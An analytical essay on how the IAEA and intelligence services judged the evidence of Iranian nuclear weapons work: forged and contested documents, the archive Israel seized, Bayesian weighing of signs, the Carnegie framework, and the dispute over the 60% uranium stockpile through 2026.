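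Cooperation at declared sites is poor evidence of peaceful intent. Iran points out that in 2024 it received 493 of the 682 inspections that the Agency carried out in the 32 countries without an Additional Protocol in force, and the Agency agrees that Iran cooperates in routine matters. But Iraq also cooperated in routine matters at Tuwaitha before 1991. In 2023 Iran withdrew permission from several experienced inspectors, as its agreement allows. Albright and colleagues report that the Agency had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained the Agency's confidential documents, including questions that inspectors were planning to ask. Any government under investigation would want to see those documents, but they would be more useful to a guilty one.

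#### Iraq's secret destruction

The inference from concealment went most badly wrong in Iraq. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and to give them up under international supervision. Iraq declared some and hid others. That summer it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, without keeping records that could prove it. It began to admit the destruction in 1992, but did not admit having made biological weapons until 1995.

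UN inspectors then had to reconstruct the destruction from pits full of debris. Engines and serial numbers survive an explosion, which helped them account for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had imported. Anthrax poured on the ground leaves much less to count. Large quantities of chemical and biological material were still unaccounted for in February 2003, when Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, warned the Council not to assume that they existed. The US and British governments had already concluded that they did. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

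Iraq's reasons for being unhelpful to inspectors had little to do with hidden weapons. Saddam Hussein told the FBI agent who questioned him after his capture that he had not wanted to look weak to Iran. The survey group also learned that scientists had dumped anthrax near one of his palaces in 1991 and never told the inspectors, because they feared his reaction.

Analysts who treated Iraq's concealment as a sign of guilt were right about 1991 but wrong about 2003. A state hiding something about its past behaves much like one hiding something current. Likewise, if Iran scraped the ground at Parchin in 2012 and at Turquzabad in 2018 to hide something, it may have been hiding work that it had stopped in 2003, or what was left of it. The Agency dates the activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan to 2003 or earlier, and it believes that Iran stored leftover material or equipment at Turquzabad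 from 2009 to 2018.

#### South Africa opens its files

South Africa also destroyed its weapons before it told anyone about them, but inspectors were still able to confirm its account. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared its highly enriched uranium without explaining what it had been for. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. He invited the Agency to inspect the sites and records of the former programme.

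The Agency added weapons specialists to its team. They interviewed people who had worked on the bombs, went through the records of the dismantling, and visited the shafts South Africa had drilled in the Kalahari desert for a nuclear test. Other team members used the enrichment plant's old operating records to estimate how much enriched uranium it could have produced, and compared this with the amount South Africa had declared. The Agency reported in September 1993 that the figures were consistent, within the usual uncertainties, and that it had found no sign that any part of the programme survived.

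Although South Africa had shredded most of its weapons designs, inspectors could still weigh its uranium and check the amount against production records that the plant's operators had kept for their own purposes. Iraq had nothing comparable for its anthrax. Iran's case falls between the two. Waste from its uranium metal experiments survived, which is how the Agency found the discrepancy, but Iran has not produced records that would show where the missing metal went.

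A state with nothing left to hide may still not disclose its past weapons work as South Africa did. De Klerk's government had already decided to give up the weapons, wanted to end the country's isolation, and was negotiating its own way out of power. An Iranian government that confessed in 2015 would have contradicted years of denials and given its opponents proof that it had tried to break the treaty. Silence would therefore make sense both for a government that had abandoned its programme and for one that meant to resume it.

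## Documents, informants and intelligence judgements

Iran has not opened its files as South Africa did, so much of what the Agency knows about the AMAD Plan comes from documents that other governments obtained and from a few people who agreed to talk. The Agency had to decide how much to trust material it had not gathered itself.

### The "alleged studies" documentation

The largest collection is what the IAEA called the "alleged studies documentation". A member state, which press reports identify as the United States, told the IAEA about it in 2005. The IAEA described it in 2011 as more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings. The material covered the green salt project, explosives and detonators, and the new payload for the Shahab 3 missile. The letters included the routine correspondence that offices exchange during a project.

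It is still not publicly settled how the files left Iran. The American journalist Gareth Porter wrote in Common Dreams (2008) that US intelligence had acquired them in 2004 from an unknown source, and that most were electronic files allegedly stolen from an Iranian researcher's laptop. He reported in Common Dreams (2009) that a senior Agency official had told him the Americans had "walked back" the laptop story. David Albright's institute suggested instead that German intelligence had recruited an Iranian whose wife smuggled the files out. Porter doubted this too, because an intelligence service would hardly confirm who its agent was. The origin matters because anyone can edit an electronic file, and the copy may show no trace of the change.

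The Agency met the supplying state several times to ask what forensic tests it had done and who its sources were, but did not publish the answers. More than ten other states also sent information, including financial records, procurement data, details of foreign travel by people said to be involved, and documents on making explosive components. Agency staff added satellite images, published papers and interviews, including the 2007 interview with a member of the clandestine network that had supplied Iran.

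The Agency then checked whether all this information was consistent in its technical content, the people and organisations involved, and the dates. It found that it was consistent and called it "overall, credible". The word "overall" allows for errors in individual items, and the Agency did not publish a rating for each one.

### Iran's 117 pages

The IAEA showed Iran much of the material between February and May 2008. Iran replied in May with a 117-page assessment that called the documents forged and the data fabricated, mostly because of faults in their form and format, but confirmed that some names of people, places and organisations were correct. These claims are compatible, since a competent forger would use real names. But the IAEA thought the confirmed facts and the amount of detail were reason enough to take the documents seriously.

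In August 2008 the Agency asked Iran to state which parts of the documents it accepted and which it considered fabricated. The request was sensible because each specific answer would have given inspectors something to check. Iran did not do so. It complained, fairly, that it had seen the documents only on a screen and had no copies. The Agency said it regretted that it could not provide any. Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to Mohamed ElBaradei that the United States had not supplied originals because it had none, according to International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*.

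Another of Porter's articles, Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), reports Soltanieh's more specific objections that none of the supposedly secret papers had a security marking and that letters from defence officials had no government seal. A senior Agency official confirmed that the markings were missing but said this was "not a killer argument", because the supplying states might have removed them. Porter asked why an intelligence service would remove marks that helped to prove its documents genuine. One possible reason is that such marks can show whose copy leaked. The official did not know whether the originals had been marked, and it seems nobody had asked.

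Iran later weakened its own argument about seals. Iran Watch's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, a rebuttal of the Agency's 2011 report, argues that making Farsi seals, signatures and letterheads does not prove that papers belong to Iranian organisations. If seals are that easy to fake, a forger would probably have added them, so their absence is poor evidence of forgery.

Iran had a better case on one document, a May 2003 letter from an engineering firm to Kimia Maadan, the company the Agency suspected of being a cover for the AMAD Plan. The text had nothing to do with green salt, but the Agency's copy had handwritten notes naming people who appeared in the other documents. Iran produced an original without the notes. The Agency replied that the original showed "a direct link between the relevant documentation and Iran".

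That is true of the letter, but only the notes connected it with secret work. A genuine letter shows that the source had access to Iranian papers, and someone with that access could have added the notes. The Agency official suggested to Porter that Iran had whited out the notes, or that there were two originals and the notes were on the other. The second explanation is ordinary, since people often write on letters they receive while the sender keeps a clean copy. The Agency could have asked the engineering firm, but Porter found no sign that it had.

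### Whether the sources were independent

The Agency relied heavily on the agreement between its sources, which it described as independent. The senior official who spoke to Porter was less sure of their independence, because intelligence services share information and one service might have obtained the material and passed it to the others. He also thought it would not be difficult "to cook up such a document", because the names of the people and institutions were easy to find.

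The possibility of a common origin weakens the evidence more than one might expect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a given intelligence service would hold a report of weapons work 60% of the time if the work existed and 20% of the time if it did not. One such report raises a suspicion of 10% to 25%. Three reports from separate origins raise it to 75%, but if all three services got the report from the same place, they are worth no more than one. An analyst who doesn't know which is the case ends up in between:

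| Chance that three matching reports have one origin | A 10% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 10% | about 51% |
| 50% | about 30% |
| 100% | 25% |

When three intelligence services agree, even a 10% chance that their reports share an origin removes much of the value of that agreement, because the services are very unlikely to make the same mistake separately but quite likely to repeat one from a shared source.

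The Agency in effect replied that the later information went "substantially beyond" the first collection. A service that only passes on a copy can't add travel or bank records that the copy doesn't contain. This makes a single origin for all the information less likely, though services can share travel records too. The interviews don't depend on any service's files, but they dealt mainly with what the network had sold and with the foreign explosives expert, not with the missile payload.

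Flaws in the designs are hard to interpret because they could come from inexperienced engineers or a careless forger. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, simulated the plans for the missile's nose and found that none of them would have worked. A senior Agency official told Porter that three laboratories had examined the documents and two had found them credible, citing a Washington Post story. The reporter, Dafna Linzer, told Porter she had never reported that.

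Agency staff disagreed about the documents as well. In 2008 and 2009 the safeguards department, under Olli Heinonen, wanted to publish a paper stating that Iran had "sufficient information to be able to design and produce a workable implosion nuclear device". According to Porter, ElBaradei and the department for external relations opposed relying on the intelligence. ElBaradei did not publish the paper, and his successor, Yukiya Amano, issued the detailed annex in 2011. Porter's account depends a good deal on one unnamed official, and he later wrote a book that called the Iranian nuclear scare manufactured. But Soltanieh's complaint about the markings was accurate, and the official's point about shared sources is sound regardless of who made it.

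### The Niger letters

The Agency had exposed forged intelligence before. Early in 2003 the United States gave it letters that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy about 500 tonnes of uranium from Niger. The US Energy Department had thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme partly because of reports that it was seeking African uranium. Agency staff compared the letters with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the "form, format, contents and signature" did not match and that the letters were not authentic. One letter bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before the date on it.

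The Agency took only a few weeks to show that the Niger letters were forged, but this made no difference to the war, which began less than two weeks after ElBaradei announced the finding. The forgery was crude, and Niger's government had no reason to withhold its real letters. A single impossible signature was enough to prove the letters false, but passing checks cannot prove a document genuine, because a careful forgery can pass them too.

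Porter contrasts this with the Agency's handling of the Iranian papers, where it treated complaints about form as an evasion. The contrast is partly unfair, because the Agency could only have checked the format of a secret Iranian letter against other secret Iranian letters, which only Iran could supply. The Agency did ask for the originals of Kimia Maadan's letters and contracts. Porter's criticism is stronger on the missing security markings, because the Agency could have raised them with the states that supplied the papers and would not have needed Iran's help.

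### The archive that Israel seized

On 30 April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israel had removed a collection of nuclear papers from a warehouse outside Tehran. The collection contained about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs. Israeli officials estimated that this was a fifth of the whole archive. Israel later gave full copies to the Agency, the United States, Britain and France.

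In January 2019 six researchers from Harvard's Belfer Center, several of whom had worked for the US government, were briefed in Israel. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes what they were shown. The researchers concluded that, if the documents are authentic, Iran's leaders had approved and budgeted a plan before the halt of 2003 to make five nuclear weapons of 10 kilotons each and carry out an underground test. For those years, this would rule out two arguments that outsiders had been able to make until the briefing, that Iran was only hedging or that its engineers had gone further than politicians knew.

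At least one document recorded a committee's approval. It did not list the members, but the researchers note that they then included President Mohammad Khatami, the defence minister, Ali Shamkhani, and Hassan Rouhani, who later became president. If there is a record of the government approving a bomb, an analyst no longer has to infer its purpose from detonators and neutron sources.

The researchers also concluded that Iran had got further than the Agency believed in 2015. By the time of the halt it had a finished weapon design and was digging a tunnel at Parchin for a plant to cast and machine uranium parts, although it had hardly any centrifuges running. The programme's leaders then met several times to discuss which research to continue. They planned to work openly on whatever could plausibly be explained as civilian and to do the rest in secret. If the papers are genuine, the Agency was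 wrong to conclude that the later work was not a coordinated effort.

Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that on their visit they saw only what Israeli officials had selected, that they had no expert on authentication and that none of them read Farsi. They could not tell whether the archive also contained material in Iran's favour. They thought the scale and detail of the papers, and their fit with public records, made a convincing case that the archive was real. The fit with public records is the weakest of these reasons, since a forger can read public records too, but forging tens of thousands of consistent pages, photographs and videos would be a huge task.

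Iran denied that the archive was authentic. Its UN mission called it "laughably absurd" to suppose that Iran would leave such secrets in "some random warehouse". Israeli officials said Iran had hidden the papers in shipping containers on trailers that could leave at once, and that very few people knew about them. Iran also blames Israeli forgeries for the Agency's recent questions about undeclared sites. That claim is harder to sustain, because inspectors found uranium at those sites, which a forger would also have had to plant.

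Even if the papers in the archive are genuine, some of the history they describe is odd. Iran seems to have decided to build weapons in the late 1990s, before it had working centrifuges, while most states decide when they have the fissile material or are close to having it. Iran also began work on a full-scale plant for uranium parts after practising only with substitutes such as tungsten. Arnold and colleagues suggest that foreign help may have made the leaders confident. The papers largely end in the mid-2000s, so they are not evidence of what Iran's leaders have wanted since.

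### Judging decisions

The Agency reports on activities, and even in 2015 it went no further than describing a "coordinated effort" of relevant work. Intelligence services try to judge whether another government has decided to build a bomb, because the leaders they advise want to know, and they attach a level of confidence to that judgement.

In early December 2007 the US intelligence agencies published the main judgements of a November National Intelligence Estimate on Iran. They had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, but only moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by the middle of 2007. By "nuclear weapons programme" they meant weapon design, weaponization and secret uranium work. The definition left out the declared enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran was expanding. They also judged, with moderate-to-high confidence, that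 Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a weapon, a strategy known as hedging, but anyone who read only the estimate's first sentence could easily have missed this.

The archive supports the estimate's finding of a halt, but it also contains plans for continued research, which the word "halted" does not suggest. A less noticed judgement, made with low confidence, was that Iran had probably imported some weapons-usable material, though not enough for a bomb. According to Arnold and colleagues, one archive document allocated a budget for buying highly enriched uranium abroad. That makes the judgement somewhat more plausible, but does not show that Iran bought any. The archive also revealed that Israel and the United States had failed to identify a tunnel at Parchin as nuclear, although both knew it existed.

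In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised the programme he suspended in 2003. When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons. President Donald Trump said that Gabbard was wrong, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service still wrote that, according to past US assessments, Iran had halted its weapons programme.

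The American and Israeli statements do not strictly contradict each other, because engineers can do preparatory work before a leader authorises a bomb. But they imply different levels of urgency, and outsiders could not test either one. Inspectors can detect uranium enrichment by sampling particles from a wall, but they cannot detect an order given in a private meeting that way. The evidence for such an order comes from informants and intercepted conversations, and an intelligence service that published it would probably lose the source. Even an accurate assessment can be out of date a day later, because the leader can change his mind.

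### Objections to third-party information

Most states do not want the Agency to act on foreign intelligence about them, and some began to object openly at the Board's meeting in June 2012. They objected to the "state-level concept", the Agency's practice of planning inspections around a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, not only facility by facility. The Agency had used the term since 2004. Russia accused the Secretariat of taking decisions "behind closed doors".

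Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* traces the dispute to several causes. The Board had found Syria in non-compliance the year before, largely on the strength of American intelligence, and some governments were uncomfortable with this reliance or had not known that the Agency used such material. The Secretariat had also used the phrase "information-driven safeguards", which some took to mean safeguards driven by spies. The Secretariat meant all information, including its own measurements, and it dropped the phrase after 2011. A report to the Board in 2013 worsened the dispute, and the Secretariat then spent a year consulting member states.

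The outcome was the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which many of the critics received well. It states that the great majority of the Agency's information comes from states' own reports and the Agency's inspections, and that very little comes from third parties, meaning a state or someone else who volunteers information about another state. This is true by volume, as the Agency receives around 700,000 entries a year in nuclear accounting reports alone. But those entries concern declared material, and one tip about a secret programme can matter more than all of them. Most of the inquiry into Iran's possible military dimensions began with tips.

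According to the same document, Agency staff assess whether the source of such material is credible, whether the technical content is accurate and whether the matter is relevant to safeguards. If it is, they first raise it with the state concerned. The Agency admits that some third-party information has turned out not to be credible.

Russia was not satisfied, and at a symposium in October 2014 its representative, Grigory Berdennikov, complained that states had to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information" and warned that the Secretariat could become a supranational body for analysing intelligence. Mayhew calls the fear unfounded and cites the Agency's quick rejection of the false intelligence on Iraq. He adds that the Agency can act only on allegations that name a location inspectors can visit.

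That second safeguard works for a hidden enrichment plant but not for much of the weapons research. A calculation run on a computer in 2008 leaves inspectors no site to visit, yet the Agency's firmest conclusion about Iran's research concerned such calculations. The Niger case is also less reassuring than Mayhew suggests, because the Agency had genuine letters to compare with the forgeries.

States also objected that when the Agency plans its work, it considers how well a country cooperates, which could become a judgement of the country's intentions. The Secretariat answered by listing the factors it considers, such as whether reports arrive on time, whether inspectors get access and how quickly they receive visas. This largely meets the objection, though a country can do well on all of these while hiding a laboratory.

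Berdennikov's complaint about trust is harder to answer. An accused state can respond properly to a document only if it can examine it, and Iran was never given copies. Promising to show the accused everything the Agency received would be fairer to states like Iran, but it would give intelligence services good reason to send the Agency much less.

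## From separate signs to a verdict on Iran

Iran had an explanation for most of the signs, and many of those explanations could be true. An analyst who judges signs one at a time may never reach a verdict, because almost any sign in a dual-use field could have an innocent explanation. Counting the signs doesn't solve this, because reports copied from the same file are not independent evidence. The Agency and its member states needed a way to weigh the signs together.

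### Combining likelihood ratios

An analyst can combine independent signs by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Signs are independent if, among programmes with the same purpose, those that show one sign are no more likely than the rest to show another. In the table, an invented analyst starts at 10% and learns of four signs in turn.

| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of a weapons programme |
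|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The defence ministry runs the work | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Its staff try to buy fast switches | 2 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| They model shock waves | 2 | 12 to 9 | about 57% |
| They study a new missile payload | 4 | 48 to 9 | about 84% |

The payload study is the strongest of the four signs, but on its own it would raise the analyst's estimate to only about 31%. Together the four raise it to 84%, because an innocent programme would rarely show all of them.

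Suppose that the analyst learned all four facts from one collection of documents. If somebody forged the collection, all four are worthless. The analyst therefore has to estimate how much more likely such a collection is to turn up if the weapons programme exists than if it doesn't, allowing for forgery. If it is five times as likely, the four signs together multiply the odds by 5 instead of 48, and the probability is about 36%. More pages from the same collection add little, except where the extra detail makes a forgery harder to believe. Much of the evidence on the AMAD Plan had this weakness, so anything the Agency could confirm from another source added far more than another document.

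Signs can also depend on one another without sharing a source. A country with a large conventional arms industry will probably have detonators, shock-wave models and high-speed cameras. An analyst who has already seen the detonators should expect the other two and learns little from finding them.

Some signs are stronger evidence when they are linked than when they are counted separately. Suppose 80% of weapons programmes and 40% of other countries' laboratories have computer codes for shock waves, and the same is true of codes for neutrons. Each sign has a ratio of 2, so the pair would have a ratio of 4 if they were independent. But a single model of a shock squeezing a core while neutrons multiply in it might exist in 60% of weapons programmes and 2% of other laboratories, a ratio of 30. The documents linking Iran's secret uranium project to its missile study strengthened the evidence in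 the same way, if they were genuine.

### Carnegie's nuclear firewall

The Agency's Physical Model has no procedure for any of this. Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Toward a Nuclear Firewall* that the model's ratings stay the same when indicators occur together. They spent six years at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, consulting experts from states with and without nuclear weapons about a framework that would combine the signs.

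The framework has five criteria, which they call the five Cs. Two are the Agency's own, the correctness and completeness of what a state declares. Dalton and colleagues add three:

- compatibility, or how well each activity fits the purpose the state gives for it, including its scale, timing and cost;
- cohesion, or how far separate activities connect with one another and cover most of the known steps to a weapon;
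- consistency, or how closely the programme resembles established civil ones in matters such as safety, security and liability.

The Agency was testing compatibility when it asked why Iran needed its detonators, and cohesion when it looked for links between projects. It paid much less attention to consistency, the most original part of the framework.

To judge consistency, an analyst needs a template of a genuine civil programme. Such a programme has an independent regulator, follows the international conventions on nuclear safety and liability, and publishes details of its work. It enriches uranium only when its reactors need fuel, and only as much as they need. It also has a plant that turns the enriched uranium into fuel rods, or a contract with a supplier that does this. A state that enriches uranium but does nothing to make it usable in a reactor does not fit the template.

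In this way the framework uses what is missing as well as what is present, and other civil explanations can have templates too. If a state says that its neutron generators are for oil exploration, an analyst can look for the investment and logistics of an oil business, and check whether the generators are more precise than drillers need. A rocket said to be for launching satellites should come with ground stations to receive the satellites' signals, and a reactor said to be for medical isotopes should come with quality certificates and a way of getting the product to hospitals. A government that uses a civil project as cover has little reason to pay for these things, because they add nothing to a bomb.

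A missing feature can therefore have a high likelihood ratio. If 70% of cover programmes and 10% of genuine ones had no plans for making fuel (both figures are invented), the absence of such plans would raise the probability of a cover programme from 10% to about 44%. The inference is weaker for a young or poor programme, which may lack a regulator only because the government hasn't created one yet.

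Iran's enrichment fits the template badly. Dalton and colleagues consider the commercial case for a national enrichment industry weak if a country has fewer than ten power reactors that need the fuel. Iran has one working nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and Russia supplies its fuel. But a country under sanctions has a reason to want its own supply, and the template includes no guidance on how much allowance to make for that.

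The technical indicators cover the fuel cycle, weapons research, delivery systems and what Dalton and colleagues call militarization. Militarization means preparations by armed forces to store, guard and use nuclear weapons, such as special missile units, training in weapon storage, and military exercises. In several past programmes these preparations began years before the first weapon was ready. They are better evidence of a decision to build weapons than most laboratory work, because a state that only wants to keep its options open has little use for them. The twelve areas the Agency examined in Iran do not include these preparations.

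Dalton and colleagues also list 15 yes-or-no questions about a state's record, such as whether it applies an Additional Protocol, and six matters of judgement, such as whether it is internationally isolated. Their method gives a colour to each activity and to the programme as a whole. Green means peaceful, yellow means dual-use, and red means uniquely or strongly associated with weapons. Changes of colour over time matter as much as the colour itself, because the aim is to start a discussion with the state before its programme reaches red.

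They also built a trial version of an algorithm that measures a country's latent capability, meaning the share of all the activities needed for a weapon that it has worked on. The algorithm separately measures how compatible the country's activities are with their stated purposes. This separation is sensible because a country such as Japan would score high on latent capability without any intention of building a bomb.

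#### How far the tests go

The team applied the trial version to past nuclear programmes and used the results to improve it. They do not name the programmes or report the scores, so outsiders can't tell how often it would have been right. Because these cases helped to shape the method, success on them would also be weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Dalton and colleagues acknowledge that a finished algorithm was beyond their resources and would need rigorous statistical modelling. They withheld some of the indicators, including the pairs of activities they consider most revealing, which makes the method harder to cheat but also harder for an accused state to check.

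The yes-or-no questions are not independent either. One asks whether the Board has had to deal with a safeguards issue in the past decade, and another whether it has referred the state to the Security Council. A referral follows from such an issue, so a single dispute counts twice. Both questions also record what governments decided, so an earlier verdict becomes evidence for the next one. Iran would have failed another question after the Board's vote of September 2026, although the vote revealed nothing new about its nuclear work.

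Dalton and colleagues want the framework to be neutral between countries, but it counts a dangerous neighbourhood and international isolation against a state. Both make a bomb more attractive, so they belong in an honest estimate, even though a government may be unable to change them. Dalton and colleagues accept false alarms because they meant the framework to prompt questions rather than justify punishment, and the bias is acceptable for that purpose. It would be much less acceptable if the Security Council relied on the framework's colours to impose sanctions.

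### What the Agency concluded in 2015

The IAEA described its method for the final assessment of December 2015 in two short paragraphs. Its staff analysed all the information on each of the twelve areas, then used the same information to understand "the whole picture", considering its "nature, amount and coherence" over time. Coherence is close to what Dalton and colleagues call cohesion. The Agency gave no weights or probabilities, so readers cannot trace how the findings on each area led to the overall result.

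The overall assessment makes four claims:

- Before the end of 2003, Iran carried out a range of activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device, as a coordinated effort, and some activities took place later.
- The work went no further than studying the science and feasibility, and gaining some relevant technical skills and capabilities.
- The Agency had no credible indications of such activities after 2009.
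- It had found no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with the possible military dimensions of its programme.

The claim about the years before 2003 is the firmest. In 2011 the Agency wrote that information "indicated" a structured programme, whereas in 2015 it stated as its own finding that there had been a coordinated effort. Four more years of information and Iran's partial confirmation of the organisations had evidently made it more confident.

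The claim that the work went no further than studies is less secure, because it depends on how thorough the search was. In the same document the Agency complained that Iran's activities at Parchin had seriously undermined verification. It also acknowledged that it had learned nothing new since 2011 about preparations for a test or about the warhead's firing system. The Agency had grounds to say that it had seen no work beyond studies, but it said that there had been none. The archive that Israel seized in 2018 points to a finished weapon design, if the papers are genuine.

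The Agency had information about computer modelling up to 2009. It also knew of a project that year to determine equations of state (formulas for how a material's density responds to pressure and heat, which a designer needs to predict an implosion) for "materials of concern". The Agency's information ran out in 2009, but it had no evidence that anyone ordered a stop then. The absence of later indications is still some evidence that the work ended, because the Agency and several intelligence services kept looking, though a few people with a computer leave very little to find.

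The Agency does not state in its overall assessment why Iran did the work, and the words "nuclear weapon" do not appear there. The phrase "feasibility and scientific studies" comes closest to giving a purpose, since a feasibility study examines whether a particular thing can be done, and the only thing mentioned is a nuclear explosive device. Even that doesn't settle whether Iran's leaders meant to build one or only wanted to know if they could.

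A government applying William Foster's 1968 test, which depends on purpose, had to draw its own conclusion. Several of the activities had a possible conventional use, and the modelling might have been for defence against nuclear attack. Neither explanation accounts for a single coordinated effort that ran from uranium to a missile payload. Unless the documents were forged, the only purpose that fits all the activities is a weapon, or at least the option of one.

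### Why the Board closed the file

On 15 December 2015 the Board considered the assessment and adopted a resolution ending its inquiry into the possible military dimensions. The main reason was the nuclear deal Iran had reached with six powers that July. Iran and the Agency had signed their road-map on the same day as the deal, and the assessment was the road-map's last step. According to the IAEA's account of the meeting, the Board agreed to terminate its earlier resolutions on Iran once inspectors had verified that Iran had taken the steps the deal required. The Board also called on Iran to cooperate fully and apply the Additional Protocol.

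The terms of the road-map made the investigation easy to close. Iran had to supply written explanations by 15 August 2015, answer questions about them and finish all the agreed activities by 15 October, but its explanations did not have to be convincing. The Agency could therefore report that Iran had completed everything on schedule while, in the same document, rejecting Iran's account of the building at Parchin and noting that Iran had not explained its detonator work of 2000 to 2003.

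Supporters of the deal cared more about what Iran would do next. John Kerry, then the US secretary of state, told reporters in June 2015 that Washington already knew what Iran had done and was concerned with the future. Insisting on a confession might have prevented an agreement that limited Iran's enrichment and gave inspectors much wider access. The Carnegie Endowment's analysts noted that the Agency could still pursue any credible new information. They were right, since inspectors took the samples at Turquzabad and Varamin while Iran was still applying the Additional Protocol.

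Critics, including Chin and Lincy, thought the report left too many questions open to be called "final". Without knowing how far Iran had got before 2003, nobody could estimate well how long it would need to finish a weapon if it started again. Closing the file also set a bad precedent, since Iran had rebuilt the suspect building at Parchin before letting anyone in and faced no penalty for it.

It also gave Iran a legal argument that it still uses, that the Board settled these matters in 2015. The Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian version of the Agency's confidential report of November 2026, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which includes Rafael Grossi's reply. He wrote that the Board's resolutions of 2025 and 2026 dealt with possible undeclared nuclear material that the Agency had identified since 2020 and Iran had not explained, not with the issues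 of 2015. This distinction is legally sound, because the duty to declare uranium does not lapse when the Board closes an inquiry into weapons research. It is harder to defend historically, since the uranium probably comes from the same programme.

Given what the Board knew in 2015, the bargain was reasonable. A full confession was unlikely, and access was more useful than another year of denials. But the bargain's value depended on the access lasting. The United States left the deal in May 2018, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The Agency then had neither the access nor a full account of Iran's past activities.

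### Hedging and the 440.9 kilograms

Dalton and colleagues distinguish hedging, which is deliberate, from latency, where the same capability arises as a side effect of peaceful work. An enrichment plant looks the same whether a government is hedging, has only latent capability, or has already decided to build a bomb. A hedging government may not know what it will do, or may have decided to build a weapon only under some condition, such as if it is attacked.

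Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium is the hardest case. The Agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the bombing began in June 2025. That would be enough for ten weapons by the Agency's yardstick if Iran enriched it further, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). The yardstick is 25 kg of uranium-235 per weapon, and 60% of 440.9 kg is about 265 kg.

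By the standard measure of enrichment effort, a country with 60% uranium has done roughly 99% of the work of reaching 90%. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Enrichment to 60% leaves two-thirds of an atom, on average, and going on to 90% removes only about half an atom more.

According to SpaceWar, the Agency has said that Iran is the only country without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60%. Power stations don't use such material, and Dalton and colleagues treat any enrichment above 20% as a particularly significant sign. Hardly anyone finds a purely civil explanation convincing, but people who agree on all of this still disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb or wanted leverage in negotiations.

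An invented example shows why the stockpile does not settle the argument. Suppose that a country with purely civil aims would build up such a stock 1% of the time, one seeking leverage 50% of the time, and one that had decided on a bomb 60% of the time. Two analysts start with different views of the country:

| | Civil aims | Leverage | Decision to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A, before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
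| Analyst A, after | 3% | 69% | 28% |
| Analyst B, before | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Analyst B, after | 3% | 21% | 76% |

Both analysts are now nearly sure that Iran's aims aren't civil, and both think a decision much more likely than before. Yet they disagree more than they did at the start, with one at 28% and the other at 76%. The stockpile has nearly ruled out civil aims, the possibility they agreed on, but has barely changed their disagreement about Iran's leaders.

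To tell whether a country is enriching for leverage or has decided to build a bomb, an analyst needs signs that are common in one case and rare in the other. Openness is one sign of leverage, because a bargaining chip works only if the other side can see it, while a government racing for a bomb has good reason to hide its material. Iran declared its enrichment to 60% and let inspectors measure the stock until June 2025. It also increased its enrichment after the United States left the deal, as one would expect of a country seeking concessions from Washington in exchange for restoring it. And Iran did offer to trade. According to Tabnak, the memorandum that Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June 2026 provided for deciding what would happen to the stock in a final agreement, including by diluting it in Iran under the Agency's supervision.

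Those who infer a decision to build weapons can answer that a patient government would also build up the stock in the open, where nobody had a clear legal ground to stop it, and leave the short last step until the end. They can add that ten weapons' worth seems more than a bargainer would need, although a bargainer whose first offer fails may keep adding to the stock. I think the timing and openness fit a bid for leverage somewhat better, but only because Iran kept the material at 60% for years when it could have gone on to 90%.

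The two readings would be much easier to tell apart with evidence of current work on the weapon itself, such as a secret plant enriching uranium to 90%, the casting of metal parts or the training of a nuclear missile unit. In 2025 the Agency reported no credible indications of a continuing structured programme. US intelligence judged that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one, but the Israeli government disagreed.

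### From the June 2025 finding to the referral

The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the Agency, which planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and inspectors have never seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the Agency's admission that it does not know the plant's "exact location, status for safeguards purposes or whether it contains nuclear material". Diplomats think the plant is in a network of tunnels that the United States and Israel have bombed.

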